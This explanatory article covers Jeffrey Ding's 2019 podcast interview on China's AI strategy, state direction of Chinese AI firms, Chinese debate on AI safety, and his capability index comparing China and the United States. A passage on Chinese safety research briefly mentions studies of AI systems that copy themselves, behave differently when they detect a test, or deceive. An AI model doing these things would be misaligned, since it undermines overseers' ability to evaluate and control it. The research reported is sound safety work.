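# Jeffrey Ding on China's AI Strategy and the US–China Race (AI Alignment Podcast, 2019)

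## The 2019 episode and the report behind it

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Policymakers and researchers in the United States and Europe have since argued about how capable China is in AI, how firmly its government steers AI development, and whether China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, are in an arms race. *China’s AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019) is a Future of Life Institute podcast interview on these questions with Ding, a researcher who specialises in what Chinese officials, companies and journalists write about AI in Chinese.

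The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the conversation on 16 August 2019 in its AI Alignment Podcast. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The series often discusses it in relation to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The host, Lucas Perry, spent much of the seventy-odd minutes reading out findings from Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) and asking Ding to expand on them. Ding amended several of them, so the episode also updates the report, which had come out seventeen months earlier.

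Ding was then the China lead at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and a Rhodes scholar writing a doctorate in international relations. He had worked at the US State Department and at Hong Kong's Legislative Council, and in June 2019 he had testified on Chinese AI before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He moved from Shanghai to Iowa City at age three, when his parents went there for graduate school. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, he recalled keeping up his Chinese at three-hour weekend classes in an apartment basement.

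### Translating Chinese sources

The report and Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, came out of the same work. GovAI had just started and wanted interns, preferably ones who read Chinese. Ding joined, and while researching the report he kept finding texts that few Western analysts had used. One was a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by the internet company Tencent and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. He translated chapters and emailed them to colleagues, who liked them, and the emails grew into a weekly newsletter. It had reached 48 issues by April 2019, according to The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019), and was still running in 2026, when ChinAI published *Around the Horn (26th episode)* as issue 365. In *ChinAI Newsletter*, Ding describes the newsletter as a bet that the best-informed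 people on many of these issues are Chinese people writing in Chinese.

The case for the method is that leading Chinese researchers read English, while few Western researchers read Chinese. Ding (2019), in *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*, wrote that a breakthrough at DeepMind or OpenAI, or an op-ed by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, appears in Chinese within a day or two, with analysis, because Chinese technology outlets compete hard for readers. Nothing comparable happened from Chinese into English. Andrew Ng, a former chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, had made the same point years earlier, according to TechNode's *China Tech Talk 76 US vs China AI asymmetries with Jeffrey Ding* (2019). These are the impressions of people who work across both communities, and Ding gives no figures for how many researchers read the other language.

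The asymmetry makes Western estimates of China less accurate. English-language headlines reported that Chinese technology giants were outspending Silicon Valley on AI. Meanwhile, Li Guofei, a respected figure among Chinese investors, had interviewed Tencent insiders and published an essay that described a much less impressive situation. Departments at Tencent guarded their customer data as private property, and the people who ran the advertising algorithms for WeChat, the company's messaging app, had no access to the WeChat team's data. Li thought the number of engineers working solely on better algorithms was "pitifully few". The essay was public, so English-language readers needed only someone to read and translate it.

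The method has its own biases. Ding chooses the texts, and in the roundup issues he previews ten articles from his usual sources and readers vote on which to translate next, with extra weight for paying subscribers. The archive therefore reflects what interested English speakers want to know and is not a sample of Chinese opinion. Chinese outlets also publish under censorship. Ding acknowledged this in *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), saying that foreign correspondents get stories that some of the censored press cannot run. He still did about 60 per cent of his reading on Chinese AI in Mandarin because so much more is published in it every day.

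Machine translation has since lowered the language barrier. Ding told Wiblin and Harris that someone who knows no Chinese might soon run documents through an automated pipeline and work from the results. Some translation errors are subtle, though. In ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?* Ding translated an op-ed by a professional translator who had tested Google Translate and ChatGPT on a sentence about "limited evidence" that bilingual children are slower to learn to speak. Both Chinese translations affirmed the evidence, with some limits, but the researchers had meant that it was too weak to support the conclusion. Current models would probably get that sentence right. Readers who don't know Chinese still need to know that an essay exists and who wrote it, and much of the newsletter's value comes from providing that information.

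### Two reasons to study China

Perry began by asking why China matters for AI alignment. Ding gave two reasons in what he called an "even if" structure, in which the second holds even if the first turns out weaker than people think.

The first reason is China's AI capability, which Ding ranked as probably second only to that of the United States. He based this on China's leading firms, universities and laboratories, its industrial scale, and the money it could put into AGI-related projects. He said national AI capability is very hard to measure and described his ranking as partly intuition, although his report also includes an index on which China scores about half as high as the United States.

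The other reason is how people outside China use the story. Ding said important actors will treat China as a bogeyman or as a "Sputnik type of wake-up call", whatever its real strength. Sputnik was the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States into heavy spending on science and technology. Ding's example was a leaked memo from the National Security Council, the US president's security advisers, on centralising the country's 5G telephone network. The memo gave China's lead in AI as one justification and, as Ding had already noted in the report, referred to China winning the "algorithm battles". He accepted that 5G may help some AI applications, but said the officials had hardly tried to connect the two.

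One memo is weak evidence. Officials used the argument, but nothing in Ding's account shows that it changed a decision. His reasoning depends only on their having used it. If people in government can defend a telecommunications policy by citing Chinese AI, then an inflated estimate of Chinese AI is politically useful, and someone has to be able to check it.

Perry connected this to a familiar worry in alignment, that developers racing to deploy advanced AI first may cut corners on safety to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Ding agreed that China is at the centre of most race narratives. But he said that when people in the US national security circles he followed spoke of such an advantage, they meant productive and military power, not necessarily AGI. Alignment researchers and security officials in 2019 could therefore use the same term for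 quite different fears.

### AlphaGo and the 2017 plan

China had its own "Sputnik moment," according to two professors who advised on the State Council's plan. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go, a strategy game that originated in China and that Chinese generals often played. The professors later said AlphaGo's mastery of the game made officials reconsider AI policy immediately. Ding collected other signs of the shock. Baidu searches for "artificial intelligence" reached their 2016 peak right after the match, and in April military scholars held a workshop on what it meant for command and decision-making. When AlphaGo played Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, in May 2017, the government banned outlets from covering the match. The national plan followed two months later.

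Ding does not put much weight on AlphaGo as an explanation. He pointed out to the McKinsey Global Institute that two of China's top facial recognition companies, Megvii and YITU, date from 2011 and 2012, so investors and engineers were already working on AI before AlphaGo. American policy was also a prompt. The Obama White House released the first of three reports on AI in October 2016, Baidu searches for AI jumped again, and some analysts later saw similarities between those reports and the Chinese plan. Ding told Wiblin and Harris that Chinese strategists at the time believed they were behind, while many Western observers took the plan they produced as a sign that the West had to catch up. AlphaGo probably explains the urgency in Beijing better than it explains the content of the policy.

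The State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan ("the 2017 plan") on 20 July 2017, the date given in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The 2017 plan has three stages, each with a minimum gross output for the core AI industry and for related industries. The dollar figures are Ding's conversions.

| Year | Aim | Core AI industry | AI-related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | 150 billion yuan ($22.5 billion) | 1 trillion yuan ($150.8 billion) |
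| 2025 | World-leading in some fields of AI | 400 billion yuan ($60.3 billion) | 5 trillion yuan ($754 billion) |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | 1 trillion yuan ($150.8 billion) | 10 trillion yuan ($1.5 trillion) |

Gross output is the sum of an industry's sales to final users and to other industries. Some English-language accounts called it market size, which is a different measure. The border between "core" and "related" is unclear, and Ding took his working definition from an earlier government plan for 2016 to 2018. In that plan, core AI covered basic research in fields such as deep learning, the underlying software, chips and sensors, and general applied work such as computer vision. Smart vehicles, wearable devices and robots were in separate categories.

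The State Council's targets required China's AI industry to grow fastest before 2020. The research firm iiMedia expected the industry to produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017, and Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) gives the figure as 15.2 billion. Reaching the target of 150 billion by 2020 would take tenfold growth in three years, with output more than doubling every year. The core industry would then need to grow by only about 22 per cent a year until 2025 and 20 per cent a year until 2030. The tenfold figure assumes that iiMedia and the State Council were counting the same thing, and Ding warns that they may not have been. The targets were also ambitious relative to the world market. China's core target for 2025 was nearly half of $126 billion, the highest forecast Ding cites for the entire world's AI market that year.

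The plan has six targets, which makes it easy to summarize wrongly. Caixin's headline said China would lead the world by 2025, but the drafters hoped for a world-leading level only in some fields. Perry's introduction, which he read from FLI's web page on Chinese AI policy, describes China building an AI industry "worth nearly $150 billion in the next few years". That sum matches two targets of 1 trillion yuan, one for related industries in 2020 and one for the core industry in 2030. The phrase "in the next few years" fits the 2020 target, but that target covers cars, robots and much else besides AI itself. A listener who thought Perry meant core AI by 2020 would have overestimated that target, $22.5 billion, almost sevenfold.

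### The report's four parts and four myths

Ding published his report in March 2018, eight months after the plan. He described it to Perry as a descriptive paper by somebody new to the area who "had a bunch of basic questions". He drew on his translations, cross-country statistics, and conversations with people who had consulted for the Chinese companies and institutions involved.

The report has four parts. In "context", Ding compares the 2017 plan with China's earlier science and technology programmes and with other countries' AI strategies. "Components" covers what China is doing about the four drivers of AI development he lists (hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI sector). In "capabilities", he estimates how well China is doing on each driver and combines the results in an AI Potential Index. "Consequences" covers AI safety and ethics, national security, economic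 development, and social governance (the Chinese state's use of AI to manage society).

Each part also takes on a belief that Ding regarded as common and mistaken. His opening table lists four such myths:

1. China's AI planning began with the State Council's plan.
2. Chinese AI is a monolithic effort run from the top down.
3. China is winning the AI arms race.
4. People in China hardly discuss the ethics and safety of AI.

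In the episode, Perry proposed a fifth, that an AI arms race between the two countries exists at all, and Ding welcomed the addition. It goes further than the third, since someone can deny that China is winning and still assume there is a race. Ding also now thought that in 2018 he had given too much weight to the central government and too little to local governments and lesser-known firms. He had started out reading mainly China watchers and scholars of Chinese politics, which led him to concentrate on government policy.

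Ding completed his doctorate in 2021 and became an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the subject of GovAI's *Book Talk*, he argues that technological revolutions favour the states that best spread new technologies through their economies, regardless of who invents them first. He returned to the Future of Life Institute's podcast on 25 April 2025 for *Inside China's AI Strategy*, which again covered the arms race, Chinese attitudes to AI safety and the translation of Chinese writing on AI.

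## How far the state directs Chinese AI, and how its risks are discussed there

In Ding's view, China's central government sets a broad direction for AI, and ministries, companies, university laboratories and local governments pursue their own interests within it. The second myth in his 2018 report is that Chinese AI is a monolithic, top-down effort. If he is right, the 2017 plan is an incomplete guide to what Chinese firms will build and how carefully.

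### Cities, ministries and the national team

A month before the State Council issued the plan, the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion fund for the AI industry. Shenzhen and other cities already had AI funds and plans of their own, and Baidu, Tencent and the e-commerce company Alibaba were making AI a core part of their business. In the Future of Life Institute episode, Ding borrowed a phrase from analysts at New America, a US think tank, who described the central government as "riding the wave".

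Tianjin's timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because its officials may have been acting on earlier signals of interest from the central government. In 2016 the State Council listed AI sixth among 69 major tasks in a plan for emerging industries, and in February 2017 the government added AI to its science "megaprojects", a status that brings substantial funding.

Ding also saw the start of a turf war between ministries, though he claimed only "some evidence" of infighting. A 2016 plan had made four agencies responsible for the AI industry: the economic planning commission, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. In the 2017 plan, the State Council put a new implementation office under the science ministry and left out the other three. By November, fifteen offices had a role in carrying out the plan, and in December the industry ministry published its own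 three-year action plan. Ding compared the rivalry with the drafting of China's long-term science plan in the early 2000s, when prominent Chinese scientists attacked the draft in a special issue of *Nature*. He cited no such open dispute over AI, only the omitted agencies and overlapping plans.

The companies are better evidence for Ding's view. In November 2017 the science ministry chose four firms, the "national team", to lead national AI platforms: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek, a speech recognition company, for voice. Under the older "national champion" model, Ding told Perry, the government almost builds a company from the ground up. The technology giants were already flourishing and didn't need subsidies to survive. Official selection could still help Baidu in dealings with carmakers and give Tencent wider access to hospital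 data, possibly reducing competition in those markets.

The state also continued to back national champions in semiconductors. A 2014 policy favoured firms such as Tsinghua Unigroup and created a national chip fund, which had raised more than $20 billion by the time of Ding's report. The state therefore directs some parts of the Chinese AI industry more than others.

Government guidance funds combine public and private money. A local government or state-owned company puts in the first capital, and private investors then help it back startups that suit official priorities. These funds had invested more than $1 billion in Chinese startups, with a shift towards healthcare and AI from 2015 to 2016. For 2016 they set a combined fundraising target of 3.3 trillion yuan ($500 billion) across all industries, compared with 2.2 trillion yuan raised by private funds. Yet Ding reported that none of the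 911 funds had made a successful exit, meaning a profitable sale of its stake. He blamed complicated exit procedures and restrictions on where and in what the funds could invest. In the episode he added that they might just need more time, which seems fair, since venture investors often wait many years for an exit. He also said that big venture capital firms preferred to invest without the government's conditions.

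Ding told Perry that he himself had overrated central policy and should have covered iFlytek, a firm that was setting up research institutes with a university to train AI specialists. He also described local governments competing for companies. One southern city, Shenzhen or Guangzhou, had given the self-driving startup Jingchi virtually free office space to move a base back from California. This correction supports the claim that Chinese AI is not monolithic, but it doesn't reduce the state's role, because local governments are part of the state and Ding believed that state-owned investors held a large share of iFlytek.

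### The state's levers over companies

More than 35 technology companies, including Baidu, had set up Communist Party committees to check that company operations served the party's objectives. Officials had also discussed taking "special management shares", stakes of about 1 per cent that would carry a board seat and the right to monitor content on the company's platforms. Ding thought company leaders probably made most daily and long-term decisions themselves, because party officials would find it very hard to micromanage billion-dollar companies. But he said he had little insight into how the committees and shares worked in practice.

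The government can also hurt a company without managing it. Worried about addictive games, it banned several, including Tencent's version of *PUBG*, and the bans reduced Tencent's game revenue and share price. Ding said a US government would find that very hard to do. He had also read that Chinese technology companies employ many more people in government relations than American ones.

Technical standards, such as how to measure the accuracy of a facial recognition system, are a less visible form of state direction. In the United States, industry alliances write most of them, with some coordination from a body in the Commerce Department, while in China a central standards agency leads. Ding saw advantages in both approaches. Central standards can arrive earlier and make it easier for firms to share data and test their systems on the same terms, but a standard fixed too early can lock an industry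 into inferior technology. Chinese firms also took part in setting international standards. When the main international standards organisations formed a joint committee on AI, a senior director at Huawei became its chair, and the committee scheduled its first meeting for April 2018 in Beijing.

The state is most active as a customer. Provincial police bureaus work with companies on the hardware, data, research and integration of surveillance systems, a subject Ding said he had not covered much in 2018. A buyer of that size influences which products companies develop, even without a party committee.

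### Control of firms since 2019

In 2019 Ding cited mobile payments as an example of official restraint, because the government had let Alipay and WeChat Pay grow in a legal grey area and only later drafted rules that treated them almost as banks. The example became less convincing in November 2020, when regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, which runs Alipay. A wider campaign against internet companies followed. The *China x AI Reference List* (2025) recommends a book that uses this "tech crackdown" of 2020–2022 and the later rules on generative AI as case studies in how China's leaders, regulators and firms deal with one another. Executives may well make most of the decisions, as Ding said, but they can still lose a line of business when regulators change course.

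By 2025 the state had a regulatory tool specific to AI. In his second interview with the Future of Life Institute, Ding described a registry that requires generative AI services to undergo a security assessment and disclose information about their training data. Officials had nevertheless let Alibaba and the startup DeepSeek release some of their best models openly. Nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it, so open release suggests that Beijing did not then see these models as assets to keep within China, though it could decide otherwise about later ones.

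Ding's emphasis had shifted too. He said in 2025 that there was "too much centralized control" over technology in China, which he thought slowed its spread through the economy, though he rated China well above the Soviet Union on this count. He also found the culture of Chinese AI startups very similar to Silicon Valley's. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* similarly describes the companies as working under "constraints and prods" from the party-state without being fully controlled by it. This summary is more accurate than either the myth or an outright denial of it. The central government doesn't design Chinese AI, but it can stop products and punish firms, and companies plan accordingly.

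### The safety debate in Chinese

Ding also calls it a myth that people in China hardly discuss the ethics and safety of AI. Official texts alone refute it. In the 2017 plan, the State Council promised initial AI laws, ethical norms and safety assessment by 2025 and a fuller system by 2030, although Ding found no further details. The drafters also worried about "human robot alienation". Ding told Perry that this could mean a future conflict between human and machine goals, but could just as well refer to the effect of robots on people's social lives. Government bodies and companies were clearer in a white paper on AI standards from early 2018, where they wrote that the design goals of AI should be consistent with the interests, ethics and morals of most humans.

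The Tencent book that Ding partly translated came out in November 2017. One chapter discusses the Asilomar Principles, guidelines for beneficial AI from an FLI conference in California that year, and calls for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. Another presents leadership on AI ethics as a way for China to seize the strategic high ground, so the book treats safety partly as a matter of national standing. At the launch, Shen Weixing, dean of Tsinghua University's law school, thought people should embrace AI and not worry too much, but Li Guobin, who led a Beijing institute for communication law, wanted scholars to tackle the legal problems before they arose.

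Two academics wrote about more distant dangers. One was Zhou Zhihua, a computer scientist at Nanjing University, who argued in 2018 that researchers should not touch some kinds of "strong AI", roughly machines with minds of their own. His essay appeared in a magazine of the China Computer Federation, which brings together many of the country's leading computer scientists. Ding said that finding the essay had changed his views significantly, because nobody had looked at it before his group searched for it.

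The other writer is Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, whose name the episode's transcript garbles as "Jao ting Wang". Perry called him the Nick Bostrom of China, after the Oxford philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The label came from Ding, in *The Bostrom of China?*, and Ding told Perry it was mostly a headline to get people to read. In the essay translated there, Zhao treats superintelligence as a threat to human existence and sets conditions for safety:

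- People would need practically limitless energy, so that they and the machines did not compete for resources.
- Engineers would build in a kind of bomb that destroys any system that tries to modify its own programming.
- The world would need a new political order based on Zhao's version of *tianxia*, "all under heaven".

These ideas are rough and have obvious gaps. Abundant energy removes only one reason for conflict, and a superintelligent system might find a way to disable the bomb. Zhao seems to know that no answer is complete, since in an endorsement of a later Chinese book on superintelligence, which Fudan University published, he wrote that all response strategies have shortcomings and "may prove ineffective".

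But Ding also gave some discouraging counts. Of the more than 150 people at the 2017 Asilomar conference, only Andrew Ng worked at a Chinese institution, Baidu, which he left soon afterwards. None of the 37 researchers in FLI's safety grants programme did their funded work in China. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed an FLI letter against autonomous weapons, three were at Chinese institutions, all at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. FLI organised all three activities, so the counts measure how many Chinese researchers had joined one Western network. Ding concluded only that China engaged little with Western countries on safety, and there could still have been a lively discussion in Chinese.

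That discussion later reached the field's main professional organisations. For its survey *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023), the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance collected 1,032 valid questionnaires, mostly from students and scholars in AI, and invited 63 experts through organisations including the China Computer Federation. The sample can't represent Chinese public opinion, but five years after Zhou's essay, his question had become an ordinary one for specialists.

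Chinese organisations issued several statements of AI principles in 2019. In May, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released the Beijing AI Principles with universities and with Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The 15 principles include respect for privacy, dignity and freedom, continuous attention to safety, and the avoidance of a "malicious AI race". A national expert committee issued its own list in June. Perry found the principles similar to American ones and thought the remaining question was how to implement them. Ding was more sceptical, saying that such statements "don't have teeth" unless someone enforces them or pays for safety research and for meetings between the two countries' researchers. He expected Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba to pursue profits whatever they had signed, as Google, Microsoft and Amazon did.

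### Shared words, different meanings

Two sides can also agree on a word but mean different things by it, as Ding said in 2019 of privacy. In China, he said, the word mostly means protection against leaks of financial data and misuse by companies, and much less a civil right against government surveillance. Chinese rules on companies could be strict. Samm Sacks, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, judged a January 2018 national standard on personal information more onerous than the European Union's data protection law. Meanwhile, the police were building what was reportedly the world's largest facial recognition database.

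Outsiders easily get this subject wrong, as Ding's own account of the social credit system shows. He wrote in 2018 that the proposed system would constantly monitor every citizen and rank each one's trustworthiness, affecting mortgages, jobs and children's schools, though he noted that only local pilots existed. In the episode he warned against exaggeration and cited Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School's China centre, who argues that Westerners project their worst fears about technology onto China and overlook surveillance at home. The warning is useful, but surveillance in the United States doesn't remove the difference Ding had just described between the two countries in how far people can claim privacy against their own government.

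In the 2025 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Ding gave two examples of ambiguous Chinese terms in AI safety. *Jiazhi duiqi*, or "value alignment", can mean what Western researchers mean by it, but it sometimes means making sure a language model produces nothing politically sensitive. *Anquan* covers both safety, such as preventing accidents, and security, such as preventing unauthorised use. A company that reports heavy spending on *anquan* and alignment might therefore be trying to prevent loss of control, stop hackers or censor output, and a reader has to look at the tests to find out which.

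The term "AGI" causes similar trouble. The translator of *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, published by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, explains that the Chinese term usually refers to broadly capable AI, not to AI that resembles human thought. The article, by Yuan (2025), summarises an interview with the AI scientist Song-Chun Zhu. He wants China to explore several routes to such systems, including models of human cognition, and not only the large language models that American firms favour. The number of Chinese "AGI projects" therefore depends heavily on the definition used.

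### Chinese AGI projects and their safety work

Perry asked Ding about Chinese organisations that aim at AGI. Ding cited a survey by the researcher Seth Baum that found six projects in China, but he thought only Tencent and the chip company Horizon Robotics came close to meeting a strict definition of an AGI project, since both named AGI as an objective. He said none was anywhere near DeepMind or OpenAI, which he described as almost unique because profits and share prices didn't matter to them. He also thought China probably had no equivalent of the Future of Life Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute, but added that "maybe we just haven't looked hard enough".

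There was more discussion of AI risk in China to find. Huang Tiejun, who later led BAAI (founded in 2018), was writing as early as 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain, according to Logogram. He was hopeful about them, but unsure whether people would meet "angels or devils". In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on the risks of AGI, and in 2023 he signed FLI's letter asking for a six-month pause on the largest models. Brian Tse, whom Ding's report thanks for its points on AI safety, later founded Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing.

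The gap in ambition has closed since 2019. DeepSeek, which a hedge fund finances, names AGI as its goal, which comes close to what Ding found missing. Safety practice is harder to judge. Ding said in 2025 that Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had found many parallels between Chinese companies' safety commitments and those that firms made at international summits from 2023 onwards. Ding also often saw the Chinese companies adapting the practices of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in their own safety papers. These are still largely commitments and self-descriptions, and his remark about teeth applies to them as well.

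Published research is better evidence, because other scientists can examine it. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* lists Chinese papers on AI systems that copy themselves, on models that behave differently when they detect a test, and on deception, and matches each with similar Western work. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory does much of this research. Its director, Zhou Bowen, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, which he calls the "AI-45° Law" after the angle of the line on a graph. Logogram credits the laboratory with some of China's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities, but finds no obvious difference between how an ordinary language model is trained and how the laboratory trained SafeWork-R1, which it presents as safe by design. BAAI has produced little safety research, despite Huang's warnings and its own part in the Beijing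 AI Principles.

Public statements by Chinese scientists need some care, because the scientists avoid contradicting the party and some may be repeating a message they were told to promote. Some also have a commercial interest. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines that were still rudimentary, and he is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security. Logogram nevertheless rejects the suspicion that such warnings are staged for foreigners, since most come from speeches and articles in Chinese for Chinese audiences.

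China's leaders may care less about AGI than its scientists do. According to the introduction to the English version of *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by the political economist Di Dongsheng, the leadership so far seems to prefer putting AI to practical use over pursuing superintelligence. However, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported in April 2025 that official plans for technical standards now included frontier risks. Ding had recommended technical standards to Perry as a first step towards managing AGI.

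China now also has a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to the worries of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, when Ding was finding his essays. Its leading figures include the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Government officials listen to them, which was not obviously true of Zhou Zhihua and Zhao Tingyang in 2018, but regulators decide what companies must do.

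## Measuring China's AI capability against America's

Ding estimated in 2018 that China had about half the AI capability of the United States. He based the figure on an index he built because people argued over who was "ahead in AI" without saying at what, a vagueness he calls the "AI abstraction problem". In the 2019 Future of Life Institute episode, he gave the example of an article that called China the world leader in generative adversarial networks, a technique in which one neural network makes fake images and another tries to spot them. The writer might have meant that China trains the best researchers in the technique, publishes the most papers about it or uses it most in its armed forces, and a country can lead in one of these while trailing in the others.

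### The AI Potential Index

The AI Potential Index (AIPI) scores each country from 0 to 100 for its share of the world's AI capability. Ding could not measure the four drivers of AI development directly, so he chose proxies for which he could find figures on both countries.

| Driver | Proxy (share of world total) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 | 4% | 50% |
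| | Financing of makers of FPGAs, a type of reprogrammable chip, 2017 | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| | **Driver score** | **5.8** | **46.2** |
| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 | 20% | 5.5% |
| | **Driver score** | **20** | **5.5** |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts | 13.1% | 26.2% |
| | Presentations at AAAI, a leading AI conference, 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% |
| | **Driver score** | **16.8** | **37.3** |
| Commercial AI sector | AI companies, 2017 | 23% | 42% |
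| | Investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 | 6.6% | 43.4% |
| | Equity funding of AI startups, 2017 | 48% | 38% |
| | **Driver score** | **25.9** | **41.1** |

Each driver's score is the average of its proxies, and the AIPI is the average of the four driver scores:

- China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4 = 17.1
- United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4 = 32.5

Ding rounded these to 17 and 33. Perry told listeners that China was about half as capable "on all of these dimensions", which is wrong, and Ding did not correct him. Only the overall ratio and the research ratio (0.45) are close to half. China's score was 0.13 times the American score in hardware, 0.63 times in the commercial sector, and 3.6 times in data.

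China's total depends heavily on its data score. Without the data driver, China would score about 16 and the United States about 42, so China would have less than two fifths of American capability. Yet Ding measured data worst of all the drivers. He had forecasts that China would hold 20 per cent of the world's data by 2020 and 30 per cent by 2030, but he found no matching figures for the United States, so he counted mobile phone users. His source, the World Bank, counts subscriptions rather than users, which is why the American total of 416.7 million exceeds the country's population.

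The number of phone users is also a poor measure of the data a developer can use. It leaves out what people do on their phones, and according to one report Ding cited, Chinese consumers made 50 times as many mobile payments as Americans. It also leaves out the quality of the data and whether a company can combine it across departments, which Tencent apparently could not. American companies collect data from users all over the world, but the index counts those users under their home countries. Ding admitted to Perry that the measure was "very raw" and that the number of phone users has no bearing on who will lead in self-driving cars. The measure has become even less relevant with large language models, which learn mostly from text.

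Some people thought data mattered so much that China would win anyway. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of Baidu, called data the "primary means of production". For China to draw level with the US on the AIPI, data would need about 5.25 times the weight of each other driver (the value of *w* at which 20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6). Data would then make up almost two thirds of the index. Ding's report gives "over four times", which is true but understates the weight needed. He multiplied the data score and divided the other scores by the same factor, which he found to be 2.29. He described both steps as "more than 2", but the relative weight is 2.29 squared.

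The commercial score is also shaky because China's share of startup funding jumped from 11.3 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017. If the score were based on the 2017 share alone, the AIPI would be about 23 for China and 32 for the United States. Without that share, it would be about 14 and 33. Estimates of total investment disagree too. Ding used figures of $2.6 billion for China and $17.2 billion for the United States, but another report he cited had $9.6 billion and $14.8 billion.

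Half of the hardware score depends on the finances of four FPGA makers, two in each country. Ding thought a different chip, the graphics processing unit (GPU), was best for training AI. Four of the top ten American chipmakers specialised in GPUs, and none of the top ten Chinese ones did. Using supercomputers as the proxy would have favoured China more. The June 2017 list of the world's 500 fastest had 159 Chinese machines and 168 American ones, and replacing his hardware scores with those shares would give an AIPI of about 24 for China and 29 for America. Ding had good reason not to do this, since supercomputers were of less immediate use for AI than chips were.

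Depending on these choices, China's estimated capability ranges from two fifths to four fifths of America's. China is behind in every version, so the ranking is much more reliable than the "half" figure. Ding called the index a "first cut" and asked readers to look at relative sizes more than exact scores. Whatever the proxies, an average also treats the drivers as substitutes, so that plenty of data makes up for a lack of chips, but a laboratory needs both.

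### The 2019 testimony

Ding had largely replaced the index by the time he spoke to Perry. In June 2019, he gave the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission a new comparison in written testimony, published as CSET's *China's Current Capabilities, Policies, and Industrial Ecosystem in AI*. He divided "national AI capabilities" into three cross-sections without adding them up.

One was scientific and technological inputs and outputs, such as research spending and publications. On these measures, a country can lead in quantity but trail in quality. According to the 2018 report, China was ahead of the United States in the number of deep learning papers by 2014, but American papers were more influential by citations. China had about 39,200 AI researchers and the United States 78,700. Only a quarter of the Chinese researchers had more than ten years' experience, compared with nearly half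 of the Americans.

He also divided the AI value chain into three layers: the foundation (including chips and the open-source software that other developers build on), the technology layer above it, and applications. A country can have many successful AI applications that depend on foreign foundations. In 2018 Ding reported that Chinese factories met less than 13 per cent of the country's demand for integrated circuits, and that China's semiconductor industry had raised 4.3 per cent as much money as America's.

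Ding last compared the two countries by subfield. In 2017 China published 900 patents on facial recognition, while applicants in the United States filed fewer than 150. The United States led in military uses, with more than seven times as many patents from 2003 to 2015 that had "autonomous" or "unmanned" in the abstract. Ding thought China might also lead in processing Chinese speech and text, for which its companies have more incentive to collect data. Patent counts partly reflect demand, as Ding said of facial recognition and surveillance, and a patent may not lead to a working product.

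Ding concluded that China was "not poised to overtake" the United States. He thought Americans kept structural advantages in the quality of inputs and outputs, in the foundation layer and in key subfields. The method is better than the index because a reader can see which part of "AI" each figure belongs to. Some of the verdicts were soon outdated, though. Ding told Perry that the American self-driving companies Waymo and Cruise were "lapping the field", but within a few years Baidu had enough robotaxis in Wuhan that taxi drivers protested against them.

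### Innovation and diffusion

Both the index and the testimony mostly measure a country's ability to develop AI. Ding has since argued that analysts should give more weight to its ability to use AI. He distinguishes innovation capacity, a country's ability to produce advances that are new to the world, from diffusion capacity, its ability to spread and adopt them across its economy. A country with a "diffusion deficit" has strong innovation capacity but much weaker diffusion capacity. *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (Ding, 2023) presented the main figures to the same commission, and *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024), a journal article, made the argument at length.

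Ding's data came from the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which a United Nations agency ranks countries on dozens of indicators. He sorted these into innovation indicators, such as the quality of a country's top three universities and the research budgets of its top three corporate spenders, and diffusion indicators, such as the adoption of information technology and the links between businesses and universities. China's average rank on innovation was 13.8, close behind the United States at 11.9. Both ranked lower on diffusion, China at 47.2 and the United States at 26.9.

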